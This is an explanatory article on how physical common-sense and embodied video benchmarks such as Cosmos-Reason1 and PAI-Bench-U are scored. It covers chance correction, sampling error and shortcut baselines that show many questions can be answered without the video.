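# Final-answer accuracy and reasoning-trace quality in physical common-sense and embodied video benchmarks

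## What these benchmarks ask and how they are scored

In video question answering, a tester shows an AI model a short video, asks a question about it and checks the answer. The models tested are vision-language models, which take images or video frames and text as input and produce text. Developers of robots and self-driving cars use these tests because a machine that moves among people and objects has to interpret its surroundings, and because asking a question costs far less than running a trial on a real robot. The industry calls the whole field, from warehouse robots to cars, physical AI.

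In March 2025, the chipmaker NVIDIA published *Cosmos-Reason1*, which introduced two models for physical common-sense and embodied reasoning, with 7 billion and 56 billion parameters, and 1,214 questions to test them on. Both models write out their working, called the reasoning trace, before they give a final answer, but only the final answer is scored.

### The questions

About half of the questions concern physical common sense, which is knowledge of how space, time and matter behave, independent of any particular body or robot. NVIDIA's *How Do You Teach an AI Model to Reason?* gives examples such as mirrors reflecting and ice melting into water. The other half concern embodied reasoning, which covers what an agent with a body has done, can do or should do next. The agent may be a robot arm, a car or a person wearing a camera.

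*Cosmos-Reason1* sorts common sense by an ontology, a fixed scheme of categories whose top level is space, time and fundamental physics. Space covers the spatial relations between objects and which arrangements are feasible. Time covers the order of events, how long they last and what causes what. Fundamental physics covers the properties and states of objects, and the ability to spot footage that breaks physical laws. To give invented examples, a question about space might be "Would the box on the floor fit on the shelf behind it?", one about time might be "Did the cook fill the kettle before or after switching it on?", and one about fundamental physics might be "Is the candle in this clip melting, or is the film running backwards?" The categories can overlap, since the candle question is also about time.

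The embodied questions set three tasks, again with invented examples:

- **Task-completion verification** asks whether the agent has done what it set out to do. A clip shows a robot arm at a kitchen counter, and the question is whether the arm has put the sponge in the drawer.
- **Action affordance** asks whether an action is possible for this agent in this situation. Can the arm pick up the bowl from where it now stands?
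- **Next plausible action** gives the goal and the video so far, and asks for the next step. The goal is to make tea, the person has just opened the cupboard, and the options are to take out a cup, pour the water, stir or close the cupboard.

Most of the detail on how the questions were written is in a later paper, *PAI-Bench* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, December 2025), which reuses them as PAI-Bench-U, the video-understanding part of a larger benchmark. For common sense, annotators wrote 5,737 questions on more than 1,000 online videos, and a manual review kept 604 of them, on 426 clips. Of the questions kept, 336 are yes/no and 268 are multiple choice; 80 fall under space, 298 under time and 226 under physics.

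This mix fixes the chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing. A coin gets half of the yes/no questions right, and a blind pick among four options gets a quarter of the rest:

(336 × 1/2 + 268 × 1/4) / 604 = 235 / 604 = 38.9%

Zhou and colleagues report the same figure. A score of 39% on these questions is therefore no better than guessing, and a score of 60% is much less impressive than it looks. Models do sometimes score at chance level. NVIDIA reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored exactly 50.0% on a separate test of whether a clip runs forwards or backwards.

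The embodied half has 610 questions on 601 clips, drawn from six collections.

| Collection | What the clips show | Questions | What they ask | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboVQA | Robots and people carrying out instructions | 110 | Is the task complete? Is the action possible? | 50.0% |
| RoboFail | Robots in situations prone to failure | 100 | The same, in cases picked for difficulty | 50.0% |
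| BridgeData V2 | Robots handling objects | 100 | Next action | 25.0% |
| AgiBot | Robots at everyday manipulation tasks | 100 | Next subtask | 26.9% |
| HoloAssist | People at work, filmed from their own viewpoint | 100 | Next subtask | 25.0% |
| Proprietary driving set | Traffic seen from a car | 100 | Next move, completion or possibility | 32.5% |

For the next-step questions, *Cosmos-Reason1* samples the wrong options for AgiBot at random from the other subtasks in the same recording, and for HoloAssist from other fine-grained actions that serve the same goal. Because every option belongs to the same task, knowing the steps in making tea, for example, is not enough; the model has to work out which steps the person has already done. The benchmark also uses uniform question templates to reduce clues in the wording, and describes actions at a fixed level of detail, since "grab the can" and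 "move the hand left" can both be true of the same moment. Some ambiguity remains, and in one next-action example in the paper, the model's reasoning trace rejects every option.

### From response to score

The testing program takes frames from the video (16 per clip for most models in Zhou and colleagues' runs) and places them in the prompt before the question. As the prompt instructs, the model writes its reasoning between one pair of markers, then its answer between another. A program then extracts the chosen option. Zhou and colleagues use a small language model, Qwen3-8B, which reads the full response and returns only the letter. A script compares that letter with the answer key. NVIDIA's *Benchmark Example*, the company's instructions for running the test, defines the result as the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of questions.

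Final-answer accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option matches the answer key. After the scoring program has the model's letter, it ignores the reasoning trace. If the correct answer is "yes", a model that tracks the sponge from counter to drawer and answers "yes" gets the same point as a model that describes a sponge that is not in the video and answers "yes".

Scoring by matching letters takes little compute and needs no judge, and two laboratories that score the same responses should get the same number. A good trace has no single correct wording, so any grade for it depends on somebody's judgement. Letter matching also suits training. *Cosmos-Reason1* rewards its models for matching answers during reinforcement learning, and *ABot-ER* (2026), a report on an embodied model, trains on multiple-choice labels that are a single letter from A to D, with no reasoning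 included.

Average accuracy depends on how the questions are weighted. In NVIDIA's original results, the common-sense average is the mean of the scores for space, time and physics, so the 80 space questions count as much as the 298 time questions. Zhou and colleagues weight every question equally. The two methods usually give averages less than a point apart, but this difference arises even when the model is the same.

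### What the authors claim, and what a reader might infer

*Cosmos-Reason1* claims that its benchmarks "necessitate reasoning by construction". It measures only final answers and leaves the quality of the reasoning traces to future work. On this view, a correct answer shows that a model has reasoned, even if nobody reads the trace, because the questions cannot be answered without reasoning.

"By construction" describes how people designed the questions. Accuracy cannot confirm that the design works as intended, since a model that found a way around the reasoning would choose the same answers as a model that did the reasoning. Readers may also infer more from a high score than the claim covers.

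A correct answer may not show that the model used the video. In a multiple-choice question about a robot at a sink, for example, the wording of the question and its four options may be enough to suggest the likely answer. To test for this, evaluators can withhold the video and measure how far accuracy falls.

Even when a model answers correctly from the video, the question may not have required intermediate steps, and the model may not have taken any. People can see that a glass has tipped over without deducing it, and a model may recognise a finished task in the same way. The relevant comparison is between the model's accuracy when it answers at once and when it works through the problem first, on the same questions and frames.

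The last is that the written trace is how the model reached its answer. A model might settle on an option early and then write a plausible justification for it, or reason in its internal computation and write down something else. Even if every question required reasoning, a correct answer would show that the model had reasoned, but not whether the trace records that reasoning.

"By construction" directly supports only the claim that reasoning steps are needed. If the questions are well written, it also gives some support to the claim that the video is used, since most of the evidence is there, but it gives no support to the trace. This matters because an engineer would read the trace to find out why a robot did something, and may be inclined to trust it after seeing a good benchmark score.

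### The scores so far

People find these questions easy. Zhou and colleagues report 93.2% for a team of human annotators, against 37.0% for random guessing over both halves together. The human breakdown contains an error, because the printed average for embodied reasoning (88.9%) is lower than the lowest of the six scores behind it (89.0%). Weighting the printed scores by the number of questions gives about 94.3% for each half. With either figure, the answer key agrees with the annotators more than 90% of the time, which supports the questions as a whole but not necessarily each one.

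The 16 models in the main comparison did much worse, ranging from 46.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model from Alibaba. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 61.8% at its lowest reasoning setting and 69.8% at a medium one, though most of the open models in the same comparison gained nothing from extra reasoning.

Newer figures come from *Cosmos 3*, NVIDIA's June 2026 report on a successor family of models. It lists the two halves as "Cosmos-CS" and "Cosmos-ER". The table compares selected results. The March 2025 rows are from NVIDIA, the December 2025 rows from Zhou and colleagues, and the June 2026 rows from *Cosmos 3*.

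| Model | Published | Common sense (%) | Embodied reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | December 2025 | 38.9 | 35.2 |
| OpenAI o1 | March 2025 | 59.9 | 54.5 |
| Cosmos-Reason1-56B | March 2025 | 60.2 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | December 2025 | 64.9 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | December 2025 | 71.4 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | June 2026 | 69.5 | 61.1 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-32B | June 2026 | 65.2 | 74.9 |
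| Cosmos 3 Super | June 2026 | 66.4 | 74.1 |

GPT-5, Cosmos-Reason2-32B and Cosmos 3 Super all score about 70% on the full set of 1,214 questions, within one percentage point of one another. But NVIDIA's models lead on embodied reasoning, and the general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google lead on common sense.

NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2*, the public description of that model, helps explain the pattern. NVIDIA made the 32-billion-parameter version by further training Qwen3-VL-32B, an existing open model. This raised the embodied score from 59.3% to 75.3%, but the common-sense score only from 63.4% to 65.9%. Better reasoning about action or familiarity with the data could explain the larger embodied gain, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish between them. NVIDIA states that it trained and evaluated the model on the datasets it had used for Cosmos-Reason1, plus some new ones. A model that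 has seen many recordings from one collection may learn how its annotators divide tasks into steps, even if no test clip appears in the training data.

The embodied average also obscures large differences between datasets. In Zhou and colleagues' main comparison, the best model on RoboVQA reached 93.6%, close to the human score of 95.5%. On BridgeData V2, where the task is to choose a robot's next action, the best model reached 50.0%, compared with 94.0% for people. A model can gain several points overall by improving on yes/no questions about finished tasks while remaining poor at choosing the next action.

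Scores from different publications are hard to compare, because results for the same model on the same collection can differ by 10 points or more. GPT-4o scored 32.0% on the AgiBot questions in NVIDIA's tests and 45.0% in those of Zhou and colleagues, but on HoloAssist it scored 65.0% in NVIDIA's tests and 55.0% in theirs. On BridgeData V2, Cosmos-Reason1-7B scored 58.8% in NVIDIA's tests, before reinforcement learning, and 41.0% in those of Zhou and colleagues. Prompts, frame counts, model versions and answer extraction can all differ between two such runs, and with 100 questions per collection, each answer changes the score by a full point. Scores within one publication may not be comparable either. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) reports 63.30% for its own planning model, 66.82% for Cosmos-Reason2-8B and 61.80% for Cosmos-Reason1-7B in a single column. The last figure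 is identical to the average NVIDIA first published for the embodied half alone, so the column may well mix scores on different sets of questions.

### Trace quality in the later releases

NVIDIA's later releases do not measure the quality of reasoning traces, which had been left to future work. For Cosmos-Reason2, the company names visual question answering accuracy as the metric for both benchmarks. *Cosmos 3* evaluates its reasoning component on 48 benchmarks, and its results table contains only task scores. One of those benchmarks, on operating-room videos, uses a language model to judge free-form answers rather than reasoning traces.

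NVIDIA's *Model Evaluation Reason*, a guide for developers who adapt the models to their own video, recommends checking whether responses refer to what is actually visible, whether they stay coherent over time and how much they hallucinate, or describe things that are not there. These are sensible checks for a reasoning trace, but the guide reports no results for them. For automatic tracking during training on captioned video, it uses yes/no and multiple-choice questions instead.

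With Cosmos 3, NVIDIA released a human evaluation framework for grading the videos that the model generates. The framework breaks each video into single facts and uses a yes/no question to check each one. The questions cover whether the content matches the request, whether the motion obeys physical law, and whether the geometry holds. A model drafts the questions and human experts refine them. The framework does not grade reasoning traces, but they could be evaluated the same way because they also consist of small factual claims about a video.

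## What a correct answer proves, worked out in numbers

A correct answer is evidence of reasoning only to the extent that a model would be unlikely to reach it without reasoning. Blind guessing is the simplest alternative, and the number of correct answers it accounts for can be estimated from the chance level.

### How many correct answers are lucky

Suppose a model can solve a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, where it succeeds at the chance level c. Its expected score s is:

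s = k + (1 − k)c

Rearranging gives the share it can solve:

k = (s − c) / (1 − c)

Lucky guesses make up (1 − k)c of all the questions, and therefore (1 − k)c / s of the correct answers.

GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 69.8% on the 1,214 questions of PAI-Bench-U, where chance is 37.0%. By the formula, k, the share of questions it solved, is about 52%. On this account, GPT-5 solved 632 questions and guessed on the other 582. It guessed right on 215 of those, so about a quarter of its 847 correct answers were lucky guesses.

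Luck matters more on yes/no questions. At minimal effort, GPT-5 scored 72% on the 100 RoboFail questions, where random guessing would score about 50%. So k is 44%, meaning the model solves 44 questions, guesses on the other 56 and gets 28 of those right. Lucky guesses therefore make up 28 of its 72 correct answers, or 39%. The table applies the same formula to other scores that Zhou and colleagues report.

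| Who answered, and which questions | Score (%) | Chance (%) | Solved, k (%) | Lucky share of correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, all questions | 93.2 | 37.0 | 89 | 4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, RoboVQA | 93.6 | 50.0 | 87 | 7 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort), all questions | 69.8 | 37.0 | 52 | 25 |
| GPT-5 (minimal effort), RoboFail | 72.0 | 50.0 | 44 | 39 |
| GPT-5 (minimal effort), BridgeData V2 | 38.0 | 25.0 | 17 | 54 |

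The idea is much older than language models. Robert Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explains how early users of multiple-choice exams subtracted a fraction of the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. With four options, guessing produces about one right answer for every three wrong ones, so they subtracted one point for every three wrong answers. If nobody leaves a question blank, dividing the corrected score by the number of questions gives exactly k.

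### What the formula leaves out

Frary calls "correction for guessing" a severe misnomer because the corrected score does not estimate what a person would have scored without guessing. In *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, Frederic Lord (1974) calls the assumption that people either know an answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible".

Partial knowledge is the main problem. Frary imagines someone who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can rule out one wrong option on each. Guessing among the other three gives 5 right and 10 wrong on average. The formula then estimates that this person knows 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔, of the answers, although the true number is zero.

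An AI model that uses a shortcut is in much the same position. It might have learned to answer "yes, the task is complete" whenever a robot's gripper is open and the arm is still. That rule would often give the right answer, but it requires the video, so Zhou and colleagues' finding that accuracy falls to about chance without any frames does not rule it out.

To allow for shortcuts, let r be the share of questions the model reasons through correctly, and g its accuracy on the rest. Then:

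r = (s − g) / (1 − g)

If g equals chance, r equals k. For GPT-5's score of 69.8%, raising g from 37% to 50% lowers r from 52% to 40%, and a g of 60% lowers it to about 25%. If shortcuts alone succeed 69.8% of the time, r is zero. On BridgeData V2, ruling out one wrong option per question would cut r from 17% to 7%. In each example the score stays the same, so we can't determine r from the score alone.

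The formula can also underestimate what a model can do. If the model has learned something false that leads it to pick a particular wrong option, its accuracy on the questions it cannot solve drops below chance, and k comes out too low. But shortcuts are a more serious problem for a benchmark presented as requiring reasoning, because they raise the score of a model that lacks the ability.

### Sampling error

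All of these figures also depend on which questions the annotators happened to write. For n independent questions, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n)

The 95% margin of error is 8.8 points either way for a score of 72% on 100 questions, and 2.6 points for 69.8% on all 1,214. Correcting for chance widens the margin because it divides by 1 − c, where c is the probability of guessing correctly. On RoboFail, k, the share of questions answered without guessing, could be between 26% and 62%, and the share of correct answers that were lucky guesses could be between 24% and 58%.

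Guessing by coin flip would score between 40% and 60% on RoboFail in about 95% of tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 58% is inside that range, so this result alone does not show that it did better than guessing. The top scores, 72% for GPT-5 and 71% for GPT-4o and two Qwen3-VL models, are too close to rank those models.

Two models tested on the same questions should be compared on the questions that only one of them gets right. Suppose a set of 100 questions has 20 of these, and one model gets 12 right while the other gets 8. The first model leads by four points, but two equally good models would split at least this unevenly about half the time. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

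### Evidence from a single answer

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the same point one question at a time. Let R stand for "the model reasoned soundly about this question". Then:

P(R | correct) = P(correct | R) × P(R) / [P(correct | R) × P(R) + P(correct | not R) × (1 − P(R))]

A correct answer multiplies the odds of sound reasoning (R) by P(correct | R) / P(correct | not R). If sound reasoning always succeeds and the alternative is a blind guess, this ratio is 2 for a yes/no question and 4 for a question with four options. Someone who started at 50% should move to 67% after a correct yes/no answer and to 80% after a correct four-option answer. If the alternative is a shortcut that works 80% of the time, the ratio is only 1.25, and the probability moves from 50% to 56%.

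Asking more questions helps rule out luck but does much less to rule out a good shortcut. Ten correct yes/no answers in a row multiply the odds of consistent reasoning over coin-flipping by 1,024, but they multiply the odds of consistent reasoning over a shortcut that is right nine times in ten by only about 2.9.

A wrong answer is also weak evidence of bad reasoning, because sound reasoning can start from a misread detail. A model that mistakes the edge of a drawer for the edge of the counter may reason validly and still wrongly conclude that the sponge is not in the drawer. If a question depends on five visual details and a model reads each correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right only 59% of the time.

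Suppose such slips make sound reasoning give a wrong answer on 20% of yes/no questions. A wrong answer then multiplies the odds of R by 0.2/0.5, which lowers its probability from 50% to 29% rather than to zero. A correct answer is also weaker evidence, raising the probability to 62% instead of 67%.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that something like this explains why written reasoning did not help the Qwen3-VL models. They argue that if the vision component misses a small region or a brief change, the text that follows lacks the information it needs. They cite GPT-5's gains from reasoning as support because, they say, it reasons visually as well as in text, but GPT-5 also differs from Qwen3-VL in many other ways.

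Cognitive scientists call the general problem performance versus competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely behaviour meets the standard for success on a task, and competence as the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student may perform well without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because of panic. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of infants, who stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they expect things to fall, and that they drop toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing of gravity.

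A language model can fail a question even when it has the ability being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model that cannot reply in the format a test requires may still assign the right answer a higher probability. Millière and Rathkopf discuss an experimental model that fails a common-sense question about glow sticks and jars when limited to a few steps of internal computation, but gets it right when allowed more. In video tests, the model may also never see the deciding moment, since a 40-second clip reduced to 16 frames leaves about two and a half seconds between frames.

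Poor visual perception can excuse a model's errors when the claim is that the model can reason about physical events, but not when someone is about to use the model to control a robot arm.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

So far, we have used the score to infer how much of it came from luck. In *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, Schumann and Riezler (2025) instead asked models the same question many times and checked the explanations behind the correct answers.

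They call a question solvable for a model if the model's true success rate on it, μ, is above chance. Nobody can observe μ directly, but repeated answers give an estimate. If every value of μ is equally likely at the outset, then for a question with m options:

P(solvable) = P(μ > 1/m), where μ follows Beta(1 + number correct, 1 + number wrong)

The beta distribution here describes how plausible each success rate is, given the answers so far. With five options and 32 attempts, the probability that the question is solvable is 8% after 3 correct answers, 50% after 6 and 99% after 12.

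The researchers sampled 32 reasoning traces per question from two small Llama models on AQuA, a set of five-option maths problems, and had GPT-4.1 judge whether the reasoning was fully correct. The share of questions with at least one fully correct trace rose with the number of correct answers and closely followed the solvability curve. When a model rarely picks the right option, the reasoning behind its few correct answers tends to be faulty.

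The study also reports the share of correct answers with sound reasoning, which we can use to test the know-or-guess formula. The formula predicts that this share will be one minus the lucky share.

| Model and task | Accuracy (%) | Chance (%) | Sound share predicted by formula (%) | Sound share according to judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 1B, AQuA maths | 41.9 | 20.0 | 65 | 47.0 |
| Llama3 8B, AQuA maths | 77.2 | 20.0 | 93 | 81.5 |
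| Llama3 8B, MATH problems | 71.7 | 25.0 | 87 | 63.3 |
| Aya 8B, where a photo was taken | 46.4 | 25.0 | 61 | 47.0 |
| Aya 8B, when a photo was taken | 41.9 | 33.3 | 31 | 48.5 |

In the first four rows, the formula's estimates are 11 to 24 points too high. The comparison is rough because the accuracy figures and the judgements come from different samples of questions. The judge is also stricter than people. It agreed with them on 97% of 200 maths traces, and in the other six cases it rejected a trace they had accepted. But a 3% error rate is too small to explain the gaps in maths. There is no such comparison for the photographs.

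The last row shows the opposite pattern, and a published example suggests why. In its reasoning trace, a model dates a photograph of a rugby match to the 1950s or 1960s from the players' clothes, then chooses 1961, although 1953 was also an option. The judge accepted the trace. Its observations were sensible, but the final choice may still have been a guess, so a response can be both sound and lucky.

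These percentages come from small models working on maths and still images, so they should not be applied to robot videos, but the method of repeated runs could be. A score of 60% on yes/no questions might come from a model that always solves some questions and always fails the others, or from one that is right 60% of the time on every question, which is barely better than a coin flip. A single run cannot distinguish between the two. Running PAI-Bench-U 32 times would take 38,848 responses per model, but even eight runs would show which correct answers a model can repeat.

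### Does the score measure reasoning?

Psychologists have long faced this problem with traits such as personality, which no test can observe directly. Their solution is construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define as "the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence" for claims about the thing it is meant to measure. In their review, which excluded video benchmarks, 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. They add that for many abilities, how an answer is reached matters as much as the answer, yet 81.3% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching.

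They recommend separately testing any skill that a task requires but is not meant to measure, which would suit embodied questions well. A tester could ask where the sponge is before asking whether the robot has finished, to learn whether a failure began with seeing or with reasoning.

Another approach is to compare benchmarks with one another. If a test measures reasoning, its ranking of models should match the rankings from other reasoning tests more closely than those from tests of something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as closely as with each other. A single ability estimate for each model, based on both kinds of benchmark, predicted answers about as well as separate estimates for reasoning and knowledge did. A high rank on a test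 with "reasoning" in its title is therefore poor evidence of reasoning in particular. Reasoning and knowledge may still be distinct in these models, because stronger models tend to be better at everything and the analysis did not remove that general factor.

The scoring method also affected the rankings. Across benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues found that a shared score format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. Most of this effect came from the difference between benchmarks that use a language model as judge and all the others. Replacing letter matching with a judge of reasoning traces would therefore add an influence on the rankings that might have little to do with reasoning.

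### The case for accuracy

GPT-5 scored 69.8% on PAI-Bench-U. Random guessing would average 37.0% with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so GPT-5's score is more than 23 standard errors above chance. Lucky guesses may account for a quarter of its correct answers, but a score this high requires some systematic method. The argument for using accuracy to measure an ability is that, if the test is varied enough, only the ability itself will work on all of it.

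Millière and Rathkopf illustrate this with addition. A system that has memorised a huge table of sums fails on a sum outside the table. A system with a general procedure can still solve it, and counts as competent even if no human adds that way. On this view, competence depends on how far success extends to new cases. Accuracy on new cases measures that well, perhaps better than reading the explanation does, since a model could add correctly but describe its method badly.

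The argument gets stronger with each new kind of question. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of finding an effective shortcut for any one kind. If the kinds are independent, its chance of finding a shortcut for every kind in a test with ten is about 6 in a million. In practice they are rarely independent, because the same annotators, templates and ways of choosing wrong options can leave the same clue in all of them. Ten kinds of question may therefore be equivalent to only two or three independent ones.

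Training results give some, but uneven, support for using accuracy as a guide to reasoning quality. When Schumann and Riezler rewarded Llama3 1B only for correct answers on AQuA, its accuracy on that dataset rose from 41.9% to 58.9%, and the share of its correct answers that had sound reasoning rose from 47.0% to 63.7%. On MATH, which it had not trained on, accuracy rose by 17 points, but the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose by less than one point.

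The case also requires high scores on every subset, and scores on PAI-Bench-U are not uniformly high. For GPT-5 at minimal effort, a score of 85.5% on RoboVQA's yes/no questions gives a k of 71%, but k is only 17% on BridgeData V2's next-action questions.

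## How models answer without watching the video

The last section's formula, r = (s − g) / (1 − g), needs a value for g, the accuracy a model can reach without the ability being tested. Testers can estimate part of g by removing some of the input, such as the video or the order of its frames, and counting how many questions a model still answers correctly.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, ran such experiments on 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks, PAI-Bench-U among them, with about 300 questions from most of them. They call a model or program that answers from incomplete input an attacker. The exploitability of a benchmark, ε, is the accuracy of the best attacker minus chance, c:

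ε = max acc(attacker) − c

The attackers come in five levels, each with more access than the one before. The best attacker from a lower level stays in the running at the next, so ε can only rise. A benchmark breaks at the first level where

ε ≥ s* − c − 5 points

Here s* is the accuracy of a reference model that watches the video, usually Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames. Since c appears on both sides, the rule is equivalent to checking whether any attacker scores within five points of the reference model. Five points is roughly the 95% margin of error on 300 questions.

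| Level | What the attackers receive | Benchmarks that break here |
|---|---|---|
| Option | The answer options | 17 |
| Text | The question and its options | 13 |
| Pool | Other questions from the test, with their answers | 5 |
| Frame | One frame, or captions of the frames | 27 |
| Order | Shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| None | | 38 |

So 35 of the 115 benchmarks break before any attacker sees a frame.

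A break can also mean that the test is too hard for the reference model. HourVideo, a benchmark of long recordings, breaks at the option level even though the options raise accuracy only three points above chance. With 32 frames, the reference model scores 21%, compared with 20% for guessing, so any attacker gets within five points of it.

### The options alone

In ExAct, a model watches a video of a physical skill and picks which of five expert comments correctly assesses it. Claude Opus 5 saw only the comments and still got 240 of 300 questions right, where guessing would get about 60. In one basketball question it answered correctly, the right comment was the only one to say "participant" instead of "player" and the only one that gave no reason for its advice. Such differences in style can arise when one process produces the correct options and another produces the wrong ones.

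With only the options, accuracy was significantly above chance on 78 of the benchmarks. The order of the options also affects a model's answers, even when it can watch the video. Song and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B the same questions with the options in eight different orders, and on the median benchmark its choice changed on 37% of the questions. Most of these changes cancelled out, so accuracy varied by a median of only five points, but that is still more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

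### The question and its options

One question in MMR-V involves choosing a suitable title for a video from eleven options. Ten are generic phrases about ratings, technology and office life, and one is the name of an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 both chose the episode name without seeing the video. On VAU-Bench, the better of the two text-only models scored 96%, slightly higher than the reference model scored with the video.

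*Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial models on the questions and answer options from three widely used benchmarks, without video or subtitles. The table shows three of the seven models. The last column applies the know-or-guess formula to the paper's figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Benchmark | Chance (%) | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, less lucky guesses (%) |
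|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMME | 25.0 | 47.0 | 48.2 | 58.2 | 44 |
| VideoMMMU | 9.8 | 38.6 | 41.0 | 61.1 | 57 |
| MMVU | 19.8 | 46.6 | 57.1 | 63.4 | 54 |

They conclude that text alone is enough to answer 40% to 60% of the questions, but that range includes lucky guesses. Corrected for guessing, the range is about 27% (GPT-5-mini on VideoMME) to 57%.

VideoMME excludes questions that a leading model could answer without the video when the benchmark was built. Later models know more and are better at eliminating wrong options, so they can answer some of the remaining questions without the video. Evaluators should therefore report the model and date for any text-only baseline, and rerun it when stronger models appear.

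Zhang and colleagues sort the text-only successes into four kinds:

- The wording may give the answer away. Asked how a cookie changes after somebody decorates it, a model can pick "It becomes more colorful".
- General knowledge may be enough, as when the question is what a person relies on while descending a cliff, and the answer is a rope.
- A model may eliminate absurd options. Cooking oil goes into the wok, since the alternatives are the sink, the floor and the counter.
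- A model may imagine a typical video that happens to match the real one, such as a cat grooming itself.

All four could affect embodied questions. If the wrong options for a robot's next step include an obviously unreasonable action, a model can rule it out without watching the video, as it can with the oil. The AgiBot and HoloAssist questions reduce this risk because all their options belong to the same task, but a model may still have learned which step usually comes late in that task.

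### Answers without video can involve reasoning

Working out that people don't pour oil on the floor takes knowledge of kitchens and a simple inference. A model that sees only the options, without the question, may also be reasoning. Suppose the options are "take out a cup", "pour the water", "stir" and "close the cupboard". The model can infer that somebody is making tea and that the question asks about the next step, then consider which step a question-writer would probably choose. This differs from noticing that one option uses the word "participant", but the benchmark scores a correct answer the same either way.

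Accuracy without the video shows that a question fails to test sight, a serious fault in a video benchmark, but it does not show that the model failed to reason. It is especially hard to judge whether a model reasoned about physical common sense, because a model that knows from text that ice melts in a warm room has some of the knowledge the questions are meant to test. Song and colleagues allow for a version of this problem when they say that a knowledge benchmark could be exempt from the text level, although they still apply every level to every benchmark.

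Removing the answer options would stop models from eliminating wrong ones. VideoEval-Pro reports that guessing and prior knowledge inflate multiple-choice scores on long videos, so it asks for short open-ended answers instead. A person or another model must then judge whether each answer is correct. Models could also still answer some questions, such as the one about the cliff, from general knowledge.

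### Other questions in the same test

TimeScope contains two questions about what a girl does after getting a cup of coffee, one for an hour-long video and one for a three-minute video. The wording, the six options and the answer ("taking some notes") are identical. A program that copies the answer from the most similar earlier question gets the second one right without understanding either question.

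Song and colleagues also used subtler attacks at this level. One gives a language model the eight most similar questions with their answers, and another trains a simple classifier to predict the answer letter. These attacks succeed on five benchmarks.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a check that designers can run before release. They split a test into five parts, train a language model on the text and correct answers of four parts, and test it on the text of the fifth, without ever showing it images or video. They repeat this for each part, so that the model answers every question without having trained on it. They then subtract the score the same model gets without this training, so that the result reflects what it learned from the test and not what it already knew.

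| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about indoor videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

For multiple-choice questions, these scores are the average probability the model gives to the correct option. For numerical questions, they measure how close the model's answer is to the correct number.

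The largest gains come on benchmarks that generate questions from templates. The answer to more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench is "2". When CV-Bench asks whether books or another object is closer, the answer is books in 60 of 64 cases. MMMU has few patterns like these, but GPT-4o answers 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, apparently from prior knowledge. An ordinary text-only test reveals the weakness in MMMU but can miss the one in VSI-Bench, where untrained models score close to chance.

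A model can pick up such patterns without seeing the test. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but different scenes. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video and 18.8 points without it. Someone who saw only the first gain would probably have attributed it to better spatial reasoning.

Cosmos-Reason2's embodied score rose by 16 points after NVIDIA trained it partly on collections that also supply the test clips. Testing the model on the questions alone, before and after that training, would show how much of the gain depends on the video. This check is more important because the benchmark uses uniform templates that repeat the same question many times, so the usual answer to each template is easier to learn.

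Designers can also use the method to find which questions to fix. In a trial on VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues used handwritten filters based on answer statistics to remove 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. The trained model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 with text only and from 57.1 to 48.7 with video, so the gap widened from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing the same share of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, which indicates that the gap widened because of which questions were removed.

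### One frame, or a description

At the frame level, one attacker is given only the middle frame of the video. Another is given 32 one-sentence captions, one per sampled frame, written by a small captioning model that has no access to the question. In a NExT-QA example from Song and colleagues, the question is why a blade stopped moving, and the options are a baby, a flat battery, a man, a lady and some girls. The captions describe a man with a small drone in a garden and mention no baby, lady or girl. Claude Opus 5 correctly chose the man when given the captions, but chose the battery when given only one frame.

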